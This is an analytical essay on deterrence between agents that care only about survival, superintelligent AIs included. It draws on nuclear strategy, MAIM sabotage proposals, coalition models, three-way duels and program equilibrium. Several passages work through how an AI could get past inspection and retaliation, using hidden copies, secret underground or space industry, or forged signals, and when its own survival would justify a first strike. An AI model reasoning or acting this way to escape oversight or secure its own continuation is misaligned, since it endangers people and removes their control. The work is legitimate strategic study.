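Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim. If I is 1 and D is 100, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of disarming the victim needs a prize worth about 12 to justify the attack. At 50 per cent it needs 102, and at 10 per cent it needs 910. A state can also deter by threatening more damage, which raises D. Once the threatened damage is fatal, however, only a higher probability of retaliation will further deter a survival-only agent.

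The second requirement is easy to overlook because nuclear attacks are hard to disguise. Satellites can track a missile from its launch. If somebody smuggles a bomb into a city, the mixture of isotopes in the fallout can reveal which country made its nuclear material. *Colder Wars* points out that a country which secretly gave a bomb to terrorists would still get the blame.

The third requirement has always been the most doubtful. A state that has lost its cities can't save them by destroying somebody else's. Human leaders may still retaliate from anger, duty or concern for the survivors, so an attacker can't assume they won't. A survival-only agent has none of these motives.

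### The threat of a doomed agent

Den Otter hoped that superintelligences would deter one another, but deterrence is hard to sustain between agents that care only about survival. Once such an agent is certain to die, it gains nothing by retaliating. It has no reason to hold back either, but the attacker can give it one by promising to spare it if it does not fire. Even a 1 per cent chance that the promise is sincere is better than certain death. The attacker can work this out in advance, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it.

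This problem arises only for threats that an agent would carry out after losing all hope of survival. If an attack leaves the victim a fair chance of survival, and destroying the attacker's remaining weapons would improve that chance, the victim has an ordinary reason to fire back. Agents that care only about their own survival are therefore least able to deter the most lethal attacks.

Schelling suggested a way to make some otherwise unbelievable threats work. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, since both would die. But if one moves towards the edge, the risk of an accident rises, and the other may give way. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A survival-only agent can use it too, because nobody has to choose death at the end, but it must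 arrange in advance for something other than its own later choice to trigger the retaliation.

### Retaliation by machine

One such arrangement is a machine that retaliates automatically, regardless of what its owner wants when it fires. An agent has good reason to build one while it is alive and hopeful, because the machine makes an attack less likely.

The Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, came close to this. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once somebody switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. If it detected one and then found that its link to the country's leaders was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a more junior official in a protected bunker. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts disagree about how the system worked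 and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

An official who cared only about survival would have had no more reason to fire than the dead leaders. Agents that care only about survival would therefore need to leave the bunker empty or staff it with someone who wanted revenge. They would also have to tell their neighbours about the machine, since a secret one deters nobody. And they would have to be unable to turn it off during an attack, or the attacker could again offer to spare them if they turned it off.

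Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find automated threats more believable. They gave British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. All three experiments produced some evidence, though inconsistent, that nuclear threats were more credible or effective when a machine would carry them out. Because the threats came from an aggressor trying to get its way, the experiments provide only a little evidence about revenge for a fatal attack. Members of the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the politicians did not.

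The public had good reason to worry about automatic retaliation. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. A machine that retaliated on warning alone would have started a nuclear war. A machine that waits for both actual explosions and a broken link to the leadership is safer, because both signals have to be wrong for it to retaliate by mistake. If each goes wrong independently in one year out of a hundred, both do so in one year out of ten thousand. But a single event, such as an asteroid impact, could trigger both signals.

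Even rare accidents matter to agents that hope to live for a very long time. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of being killed by its neighbour. The two then build retaliation machines, which cut the risk of deliberate attack to 0.02 per cent. Each machine has a 0.03 per cent yearly chance of firing by mistake, and when one fires, so does the other. The total risk is now 0.08 per cent a year, slightly lower than before. If the chance of a mistake were 0.05 per cent for each machine, the total would be 0.12 per cent, and both agents would be safer without the machines. On these figures, the machines are worth having only if each misfires less than once in 2,500 years.

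Nobody could establish such a low error rate from experience. Horowitz notes that there have not been enough real nuclear attacks for an AI system to learn to recognise one, so its designers would have to train it on simulations. An enemy might also feed it false signals. With more than two agents, one could get two neighbours to destroy each other by fooling the system of either one.

Horowitz gives reasons to think states will be careful. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and they dislike giving up control over them. Better warning systems could also give leaders more time to think. He thinks states that trust their second strike will take fewer risks with AI than states that fear losing it, which are more likely to automate. If he is right, states will be most tempted to automate in the crises where false alarms are hardest to check.

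### Survivors and other avengers

The threat of retaliation is also more believable if part of the victim survives. If an agent that values only its own survival counts its copies as itself, a surviving copy may have a selfish reason to kill the attacker, because the attacker will probably try to kill that copy too.

But firing may reveal where the copy is. Suppose the copy has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if it stays hidden. If it fires, it either kills the attacker and is safe, or fails and dies. It should fire only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. An agent that wants its copies to deter an attack must therefore give them weapons good enough to make fighting safer than hiding.

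Britain's submarines instead deter attack because their crews might retaliate even after the country is destroyed. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. A crew that cared only about survival would ignore the letter and sail somewhere safe, but a real crew might obey it. An enemy that thinks there is even a 30 per cent chance of the crew obeying has a strong reason not to attack.

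An agent that cares only about its own survival could make its threat to retaliate believable by giving its weapons to a mind that is loyal to it or loves revenge. But it would then have to live beside an armed mind with its own aims. If it could reliably build a loyal mind, it might do better to offer its neighbour a reliably peaceful one.

The last remedy is for others to punish the attacker. States have long doubted promises to do this. The French president Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris". An ally that cares only about its own survival gains nothing by avenging the dead, so it will fight only if fighting makes it safer, for example because it expects to be attacked next.

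### Finding the weapons

New technology could let an attacker find the weapons a victim would use to retaliate. Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is huge and noisy, and radar barely penetrates seawater. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide under water. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes. Defenders could respond with decoys, jamming and recordings of submarine noise. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well, but never well enough to be sure of destroying them all, even though they were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea.

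Missiles on trucks are less vulnerable than they look, because an attacker has to hit a truck as well as find it. Suppose a truck can travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction, and a warhead takes half an hour to arrive. The truck could then be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys any truck within an area of 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs at least 57 warheads to be sure of destroying each truck. If the attacker can correct a warhead's aim five minutes before impact, the area shrinks to about 79 square kilometres, and two warheads are nearly enough. Better tracking could therefore make a disarming strike practical, provided the attacker can send updated locations to weapons already in flight. Horowitz doubts that an attacker could do this for every truck at once against an enemy trying to hide them.

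An attacker might also disable the enemy's communications or shoot down the surviving missiles. Winter-Levy thought cyberattacks on the command system were the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, though they might only delay retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and the American command system has more than 150 separate parts. He was more doubtful about missile defence, because decoys cost less than interceptors and a country could deliver its bombs by sea or smuggle them in. He also pointed out that nobody can rehearse an attack on an enemy's whole arsenal, so the attacker would have to risk its survival on an untested plan.

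These doubts are strongest when technology changes slowly. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, by Pimpale (2026), warns that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time to build a more resilient deterrent, and that a state with much weaker AI would not build one fast enough. Big military projects are slow. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade.

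But a state could put up some defences in weeks, including large numbers of the nets over roads and dummy launchers that Lalwani mentioned. These might be enough to deter an attacker that needs to be nearly certain of success, but they offer much less protection against a long-lived agent that cares only about its own survival and already expects peace to end badly. If its chance of surviving in peace over the period it cares about is 63 per cent, and its chance if it attacks and escapes retaliation is 97 per cent, it should attack even when the risk of fatal retaliation is as high as a third.

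### Hiding the attacker, and killing too fast for a reply

Disguise weakens deterrence even if the victim's weapons survive. *Colder Wars* imagines an attacker that throws a comet at a solar system from that system's outskirts, so the wreckage doesn't reveal where the attacker came from. The attacker could also steal the comet from a third system so that the victim retaliates against the wrong party. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and the victim strikes one at random. The real attacker's risk of retaliation falls from 30 to 3 per cent, and its chance of survival rises from 63 to 87 per cent. The victim could restore the full risk by threatening to strike all ten, but the nine innocent suspects would then have a reason to destroy its weapons.

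Speed matters less if retaliation is automatic. *Colder Wars* imagines a fleet waiting in deep space that, like Bradbury's launchers, would set off for revenge when a regular signal from home stopped. The signal would stop however quickly the home was destroyed. A patient attacker would try to forge the signal. If the defender were a mind running on a computer, the attacker might alter the mind so that it kept sending the signal after it was no longer the same agent in any sense it had cared about.

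Speed also matters when humans keep the decision to launch. Horowitz describes how fear of losing a fast conventional war could lead states to launch on warning or give junior commanders advance authority to launch. Both policies make retaliation more certain but also make it easier to start a war by mistake.

Backups help deterrence when the victim has them, but the attacker's own backups may be the most serious problem, because they can let it survive retaliation. Suppose retaliation still strikes 30 per cent of the time, but the attacker has copies out of reach that save it in nine cases out of ten. Its chance of survival is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.1), or 87 per cent, the same as with ten suspects.

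### Deterring a bid for dominance

Some people who expect superintelligence to break nuclear deterrence want states to stop one another from building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI would threaten to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. They argue that states will tend to behave this way anyway, and that agreed rules and inspections could make the situation more stable.

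MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it relies on pre-emption and does not depend on retaliation. A state sabotages its rival's project before the rival has attacked anybody, so it does not need to be able to strike back after an attack or to identify the attacker. In this report's terms, the sabotage is a preventive attack, since the danger lies in what the rival may become. MAIM also avoids the problem of the doomed agent, because a state that sabotages a rival's project still hopes to live, so its threat is believable even if it cares only about survival.

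*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why somebody might want to act so early. In its model, whoever first builds an AI that is as capable as people and does what its owner wants will dominate everyone else, so the loser has no second strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could dominate the losers completely. They also warn that if states believe it could, they have a reason for preventive war, whether or not the belief is true.

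The clearest red line that Hendrycks and Khoja offer is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this line is too close to the danger and too hard to see. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could cross the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The proposal would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would put the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

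Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have said that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no state seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. This is a fair response to the demand for precision, but it doesn't help a state that can't see what its rival is doing.

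A second objection is that the penalty may be too small. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a state might as well try. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. That seems right, but delaying a rival is worth much less to an agent that fears for its life than to a state that wants time to negotiate.

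The critics disagree about what should replace the threat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want states to make their AI industries resilient enough to absorb an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and reassurance. Resilience resembles a second-strike capability, because a state that can recover has less reason to panic. But Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like escalation, since sabotage works only if the projects are vulnerable. An underground data centre could help a frightened state catch up or an ambitious one pull ahead, and an observer might not be able to tell which it was for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a balance based on sabotage is stable only if each side can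 see and damage the other's projects, so resilience on only one side would upset it.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical that the balance can be made to hold. His co-author Oscar Delaney later estimated the odds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, for the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States reached superintelligence alone. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are personal guesses, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is fairly likely.

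### The attacker's dilemma

After a bomb in Brighton failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA announced that it needed to be lucky only once, while its targets would have to be lucky always. Computer security specialists sometimes reverse this argument, because an attack takes many steps and the defender needs to notice the intruder at only one of them. If each of ten steps carries a 5 per cent risk of discovery, the attacker gets through all ten unseen about 60 per cent of the time.

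David Bianco called this the attacker's dilemma. People who can't block an attack can use it to deter one. An attack is irrational if discovery is likely enough, the penalty is high and the gain is small. Defenders can raise the first two and reduce the third, but this deters attackers only if they know about it. Discovery tends to become more likely as attacks get larger or more frequent, and as more people who might talk take part. If a plot needs a thousand people and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it, somebody will almost certainly expose it.

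The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell precisely described the kind of opponent that deterrence works against. Their "covert adversary" is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. It lies between the two kinds of participant that designers of secure systems had usually assumed, one that follows the rules while learning whatever it can and one that will break any rule. Aumann and Lindell measure a system's protection by a deterrence factor, ε. If the adversary cheats with probability p, the others catch it with probability at least εp. With ε at 0.5, an adversary that cheats one time in five is caught in at least 10 per cent of all rounds.

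A survival-only agent is a covert adversary by nature, because it has no objection to killing and no wish to die. Let u be its chance of survival if it attacks and nobody finds out, d its chance if somebody does, and s its chance in peace. It should hold back when the probability of discovery is above

(u − s) / (u − d)

If u is 99 per cent, s is 95 per cent and d is 20 per cent, this comes to about 5 per cent, so even poor detectives would be enough. If the agent is thinking 200 years ahead and s has fallen to 82 per cent, they would have to catch it about 22 per cent of the time. In either case, somebody has to be alive and willing to impose the penalty, so the argument works best for attacks that leave someone able to respond.

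A common reply is that a superintelligence would escape these conditions. It could carry out a plot without human accomplices who might reveal it, and it could invent weapons that its neighbours didn't know to look for. It might also survive the punishment. If hidden copies raise d from 20 to 94 per cent while the other figures stay at 99 and 95, the required probability of discovery rises from 5 to 80 per cent.

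Such an agent might move some of its machines underground or into space, where its rivals could not watch, and build up its strength before attacking. Its rivals would have to discover these preparations, because once the attack began it would be too late. Suppose the hidden industry starts at a millionth the size of a rival's and doubles every month. If the rival's industry doesn't grow, the hidden one catches up after about 20 months. Inspectors with a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding it by then, just enough to deter even an agent with those hidden copies. If their monthly chance were 2 per cent, they would have only a one in three chance of finding it by then, and the agent would do better to start building.

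## More than two agents: elimination, alliances and the balance of power

When there are more than two agents, one that kills a neighbour still has to face the others. It has shown them that it is willing to kill, and may have used up weapons it needs against them. A third agent can also join either side of a war, or wait while the other two weaken each other. These possibilities can protect everybody, but they can also doom an agent that would have been safe if it had faced only one other.

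### The three-way duel

Math Goes Pop's *Martin Gardner and the Three Way Duel* (2009) describes a duel among three men. White hits his target one time in three, Gray two times in three, and Black every time. They fire in turn, White first, then Gray, then Black, until only one is alive.

If White kills Gray, Black then kills White. If White kills Black, Gray gets the first shot in the duel that follows, and White survives only one time in seven. White therefore does best to fire into the air. Gray then aims at Black, who would otherwise shoot him, and if Gray misses, Black shoots Gray as the more dangerous opponent. Either way, White gets the first shot at whoever is left.

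| | Hit rate | Chance of being the survivor if White fires first | Chance if Black fires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| Gray | 67% | 38% | 0% |
| Black | 100% | 22% | 67% |

When White fires first, the worst shot is the most likely to survive and the best shot the least likely. This can also happen when chance decides who fires next. In an example from *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, everybody aims at the strongest opponent, and survival chances again run in reverse order of skill. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* explains that this happens because the two stronger players do best to target each other, so the weakest can stand aside until one of them is dead.

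Black's disadvantage disappears if he fires first. He kills Gray, survives White's single shot two times in three, and then kills White. An agent that is both the strongest and the fastest therefore has little to fear from being everyone's preferred target, and the second strongest is then in the worst position.

The duellists in these puzzles each want to be the only survivor. Agents that merely want to survive could all fire into the air for ever. Three duellists who never miss would have a good reason to hold their fire in this way even if each preferred fewer survivors, because whoever killed first would become the other survivor's only target. *Quantum two and three person duels* contrasts this with an ordinary duel, in which shooting first is always best.

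Among three agents, accurate weapons can make peace more stable. Suppose one agent has just killed another and the third gets the first shot. If both survivors hit one time in ten, the killer wins the duel 47 per cent of the time. If both hit nine times in ten, the killer wins only 9 per cent of the time. But this protection depends on weapons that kill one victim at a time, because an agent that could kill both others with one shot would leave no one to shoot back.

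### Who would be next?

*Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) studies groups, such as Stalin's Politburo, in which any alliance with more than half the total strength can permanently eliminate everyone else without any loss to itself. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the members of a victorious alliance may then turn on one another.

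If three agents have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two can together remove the third. But if agents 4 and 5 remove agent 3, agent 5 can then remove agent 4. Agent 4 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three survive.

If an agent with a strength of 10 joins the group, it cannot defeat the other three together, because their combined strength is 12. None of them wants to help it, because in any smaller group it would hold more than half the strength and could kill its helpers. The other three can safely combine to kill it, since its death returns them to the group of 3, 4 and 5, in which nobody dares to attack. Agents that care only about survival might leave it alone as long as they trusted one another to defend together. If they expected its strength to grow past 12, they would have a strong reason for a preventive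 attack.

Small changes in strength can remove the protection. If the agent with strength 5 grows to 8, it can kill the agents with strengths 3 and 4 without help. If the strengths are instead 3, 4 and 4, the two equal agents can safely kill the weakest, because neither could then overpower the other. So an agent may be in danger because the other two are evenly matched.

The same reasoning produces a strange pattern in larger groups. Suppose all the agents have nearly, but not exactly, equal strength. Two can't coexist, because the stronger kills the weaker, but three can. In a group of four, five or six, some three members are together stronger than the rest and can coexist afterwards, so they kill the others. Seven can coexist, because no three of them are stronger than the other four, and any larger alliance would kill some of its own members after winning, so those members refuse to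 join. The stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on, each double the previous size plus one. In a group of 100, 63 would survive.

We should not expect real agents to follow this so exactly, because Acemoglu and his co-authors assume that the stronger side always wins. The contest success function gives the weaker side some chance. If decisiveness, m, is 3, then 4 and 5 together beat 3 about 96 per cent of the time, and 5 then beats 4 about 66 per cent of the time. Agent 4 would survive both fights about one time in three, so it should still refuse the alliance if peace offers it anything better. The result also depends on winners losing no strength. If a winner lost as much strength as it destroyed, 5 could kill 3 but would have only 2 left, and 4 could then kill it.

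The protection also depends on the agents being unable to trust one another. If 4 and 5 could bind themselves never to attack each other, they could kill 3 without fear. Reliable promises can therefore get a third agent killed, even though they would save two agents who fear each other.

### Buying off an attacker

Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, reach a more hopeful result by letting states give resources to one another. Suppose three states have 3, 4 and 5 units, and the two larger states threaten the smallest. The smallest can give one unit to the largest, which leaves them with 2, 4 and 6. The largest now has exactly half the total, so the other two cannot defeat it and it cannot defeat them together. It could not have done better by attacking, because the state with 4 units would never have let it take more than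 half. It therefore abandons the attack, and the smallest state survives with 2 units. Because the transfer comes first, the arrangement doesn't require any state to trust a promise.

In their theory, a state is essential if at least one winning alliance would lose without it, and no state disappears if every state is essential. Suppose a state with a strength of 1 sits beside three states with 4 each. Any two of the larger states can win without the small one, and it can't turn a losing alliance into a winning one. It is therefore not essential, and the others can divide it up.

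By this test, the agent with a strength of 10 survives beside agents with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. It is essential because the agent with 3 can win in an alliance with it but not alone. If the other three threatened it, it could give 6 units to the agent with 5, which would then have 11, exactly half of the total of 22. Acemoglu and his co-authors reach the opposite conclusion because they assume that agents can't give strength away.

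Either assumption could fit a world after a singularity. An agent could hand over energy, matter or computing hardware, but perhaps not its skill at inventing weapons. If it shared that skill by copying it, the recipient would gain without the giver losing anything, which would change the calculation. The balance is also very easily upset, because an agent with exactly half the total strength gains a majority as soon as it grows slightly faster than the others, and growth is likely to be uneven during a singularity.

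### How decisive can fighting be?

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, examined when several independent powers can keep coexisting with no authority above them. Hirshleifer's examples include Chicago gangs during Prohibition and male elephant seals. In the model, each contestant divides its effort between producing things and fighting over resources. Hirshleifer concluded that the contestants can keep coexisting only if fighting is not too decisive and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to live. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts the limit at m = 1, where m is the decisiveness of fighting in Hirshleifer's model.

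To see why, suppose that two agents hold 55 and 45 per cent of the available resources and spend the same fraction on weapons. The larger agent's share after one round of fighting is

55ᵐ / (55ᵐ + 45ᵐ)

If m is 0.5, this comes to 52.5 per cent, so the gap narrows. If m is 2, it comes to 59.9 per cent, and the larger agent enters the next round with a bigger lead.

| Round | Larger agent's share, m = 0.5 | Larger agent's share, m = 2 |
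|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 50.3% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 99.8% |

When m is exactly 1, the shares stay at 55 and 45. Above 1, any lead grows until the smaller agent can no longer feed or power itself.

Even when m is low, agents can't coexist if there are too many of them. In the simplest version of the model, with m at 0.5, two equal agents each spend a third of their resources on fighting. If the total is 100, each has 50 and keeps 33 to live on. Three equal agents sharing the same total each spend 40 per cent on fighting and keep 20. If an agent needs 25 to stay alive, it can coexist with one equal rival but not two.

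Hausken found that groups can coexist even when m is above 1, because each member would rather leave the fighting to others. A group with more resources then has a smaller advantage in weapons than its resources would allow. This may have helped gangs and states to coexist, but it would not help a single mind that controls all its own machines.

Fighting between armies seems to have been quite decisive historically. Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch (2017), in *The Strategy of Conquest*, found no clear measurements of m, but they cite the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that an army twice the size of its opponent almost never lost. Such an army wins 59 per cent of the time if m is 0.5, 80 per cent if m is 2, and 94 per cent if m is 4, so Clausewitz's remark implies a value well above 1. Weapons that let a small power destroy a large one make size matter less and so lower m.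 By this measure, a secure nuclear second strike helps several powers to coexist.

### Growing stronger by killing

In *The Strategy of Conquest*, rulers fight their neighbours, and the winner takes everything the loser had. If m is above 1 and at least three rulers remain, all of them choose to attack, and the wars continue until one ruler has everything. Even the weakest ruler attacks, because if it waits, its rivals will conquer one another and the survivors will be harder to beat.

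Suppose there are three equally strong rulers. If m is 2, a ruler that fights the other two in succession wins the first fight half the time. It is then twice as strong as its remaining rival and wins the second fight 80 per cent of the time, so its overall chance is 40 per cent. If it waits for the others to fight and then faces the winner, its chance is only 20 per cent. If m is 0.5, waiting is better, with a 41 per cent chance against 29 per cent for attacking. Peace then becomes possible, because no ruler wants to start a fight that would set off all the rest. Peace fails if one ruler is so rich that the others try to take its land anyway.

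These rulers want territory, whereas an agent that wants only to survive would not give up a 95 per cent chance of living in peace for a 40 per cent chance of surviving a war. But a war between its neighbours would leave it beside a winner twice its size. If m is 2 and the agent expects the winner to attack, then by the threshold formula for two agents it should attack first when it thinks the chance of such a war is above 73 per cent. Three agents who all prefer peace can therefore go to war because each suspects that the other two are about to fight each other.

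Dziubiński and colleagues see their pattern in the rise of the first Chinese empire. After more than two centuries of war among several large states, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BC, beginning with Han, the weakest. The others had allied against Qin many times, but Qin had broken up these alliances by offering separate terms to individual members. The ability to buy off enemies therefore does not always preserve the balance of power.

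Adding more rivals does not necessarily preserve a balance of power. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models families that build up power and pass it on, where more power improves their chances of winning conflicts over resources. Closely matched rivals keep building to avoid falling behind, while those far behind become discouraged. In a small society this competition can keep everyone roughly equal, but beyond a certain population equality becomes unstable and power ends up with a few. The losers in this model survive with little power, but agents may be less willing to leave weak neighbours alive if those neighbours might become strong again.

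### One superintelligence or many?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several would remain after the first ones appeared, which they call the polarity problem. In their basic model, every AI takes the same time to become capable of attack or defence, but some start later than others. A finished defence stops every attack. Only the leader remains if

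time to develop an attack < time to develop a defence + the defender's lag

Falling far enough behind an attacker can be fatal even if defence is ten times as quick to develop as attack. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to develop and a defence takes 3. A rival 15 days behind has its defence ready on day 18 and survives, but a rival 60 days behind is still defenceless when the attack comes on day 30.

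The lags between AI projects tend to be shorter when there are more of them. If AIs appear at random times over two years, the average gap between the first and second is eight months when there are two of them and two months when there are eleven. If an attack takes five months and a defence takes one, the leader could eliminate any rival more than four months behind. A single rival would usually be that far behind, but the closest of ten usually would not.

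A leader with many rivals also has to beat every one of them to end up alone. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attacker is at least 92 per cent sure of beating one rival. If it had a 92 per cent chance against each of ten rivals and the results were independent, its chance of beating them all would be only 43 per cent. The results might not be independent, though, since a weapon that surprises one rival may surprise all of them.

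Uncertainty about who is ahead also favours defence, because an AI that might be behind has reason to fear being attacked before its own attack is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making AIs less certain about their rivals' capabilities, which is nearly the opposite of the inspections that supporters of deterrence want. They can recommend this because they assume that AIs will not bargain, so hiding capabilities cannot prevent a deal.

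They expect a leader to attack unless failure would do it serious harm, because they assume victory is far better than peace. An agent that cares only about survival may choose differently. Suppose it has a 97 per cent chance of surviving if its attack succeeds and a 20 per cent chance if it fails. If peace offers a 95 per cent chance of survival, it should attack only when it is more than 97 per cent sure of success, so the attacker with a 92 per cent chance of success should hold back. If it looks so far ahead that peace offers only a 37 per cent chance of survival, a 22 per cent chance of success is enough to justify attacking.

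The model's least realistic assumption is that a defence works for ever. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say they drew it from cybersecurity, and it suits a mathematical proof about software much better than a shelter against bombs. If rivals keep inventing weapons, an AI that finished its defence on day 18 may need another by day 40. Survivors of the first attack would then still face the difficulties of coexistence described above.

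Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several superintelligences would be better for humanity than one. If one AI in ten shares human values, a world of many AIs would probably contain some allies, while a single AI would have only a one-in-ten chance of being an ally. They accept that a long war between AIs could kill people who had no part in it, and judging by the models of conquest, this is a serious risk.

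### When weapons made people more cooperative

Easy killing may once have helped humans to live together. The biologist Paul Bingham argued in *Human Uniqueness* (1999) that our ancestors became unusually cooperative because they could kill from a distance, at first by throwing stones, which made it easy for a group to punish anyone who exploited the others.

Suppose that ten people want to stop a killer who fights as well as any of them. If they have to approach him one at a time, with even odds in each fight, they can expect to lose about one person, so each faces a 10 per cent risk. If all ten can throw at once, he has only one chance in eleven of killing somebody before a stone kills him, and each person's risk falls to about 1 per cent. If he would otherwise murder one of the ten at random, even people who cared only about their own survival would do better to act together than to do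 nothing. (Each would do better still if the other nine acted alone, but at 1 per cent there is not much to gain by shirking.)

Herbert Gintis, Carel van Schaik and Christopher Boehm (2015) argue in *Zoon Politikon* that lethal weapons, together with a growing dependence on cooperative hunting and scavenging, ended rule by the physically strongest. A bully who could beat anyone in a fight still couldn't stop his companions from spearing him, so leaders had to persuade people instead of frightening them.

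Studies of hunter-gatherers give this some support. The anthropologist Richard Lee described how a !Kung community in southern Africa ambushed a man called /Twi, who had killed more than once, and shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, the women as well as the men stabbed his body with spears, so that everyone shared responsibility. Evidence about our distant ancestors is much less direct, since nobody can observe how they treated bullies, and recent hunter-gatherers may differ from them in important ways.

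Gintis and his co-authors also think domination returned after the last ice age, once people could accumulate wealth. Spears were as deadly as before, but a rich man could pay guards, so an angry neighbour no longer faced him on nearly equal terms.

A superintelligence might be even further from equality with its neighbours. Suppose the target of the ten stone-throwers throws ten times as fast as any of them. Each now faces a 12 per cent risk of being killed, compared with 10 per cent if they let him murder one of them at random. If he throws a hundred times as fast, each faces a 70 per cent risk, and he kills all ten more often than not. An agent whose capability doubles every month would be more than a hundred times as capable as its rivals if it had a seven-month lead. Hart observed that even the strongest must sleep, but a machine would not have that weakness.

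The group must also know whom to punish. In a band of thirty people, everybody has a good idea who the killer is, but the victims of an attack with a germ or from a hidden factory might never find out who was responsible.

A spear kills one person at a time, so after the first murder the rest of the band is alive, warned and still armed. Such weapons kept the peace in these groups because they let many people kill one at little risk. A weapon that lets one agent kill all the others before they can respond has the opposite effect, no matter how many others there are or how willing they would have been to help one another.

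## Binding agreements and a common guardian

When neither shields nor the threat of revenge can keep agents safe, two remedies remain. The agents could make promises they are unable to break, or they could accept a guardian, a single authority strong enough to stop any other agent from attacking. Either would solve the commitment problem that keeps frightened agents from making deals. But an agent that relies on either remedy risks its life on something it can't fully check.

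### Promises written in code

A program's decisions follow from its code, so a neighbour can read today how it will decide tomorrow, which isn't possible with a person. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this idea to change a game so that each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and the programs read each other's code before they act. Tennenholtz called an equilibrium of this new game a program equilibrium.

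The simplest peaceful program waits if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and strikes otherwise. When the nervous pair look 200 years ahead, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and would ordinarily both strike. If both submit the exact-copy program, both wait, and each has an 82 per cent chance of survival. If one agent submits anything else, its neighbour's exact-copy program strikes, and that agent's chance of survival is at most 50 per cent.

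Peace is then an equilibrium even if the agents meet only once. In the repeated games described earlier, the victim had to survive a betrayal to punish it. Here the punishment comes at the same moment as the betrayal, so it doesn't depend on the victim surviving.

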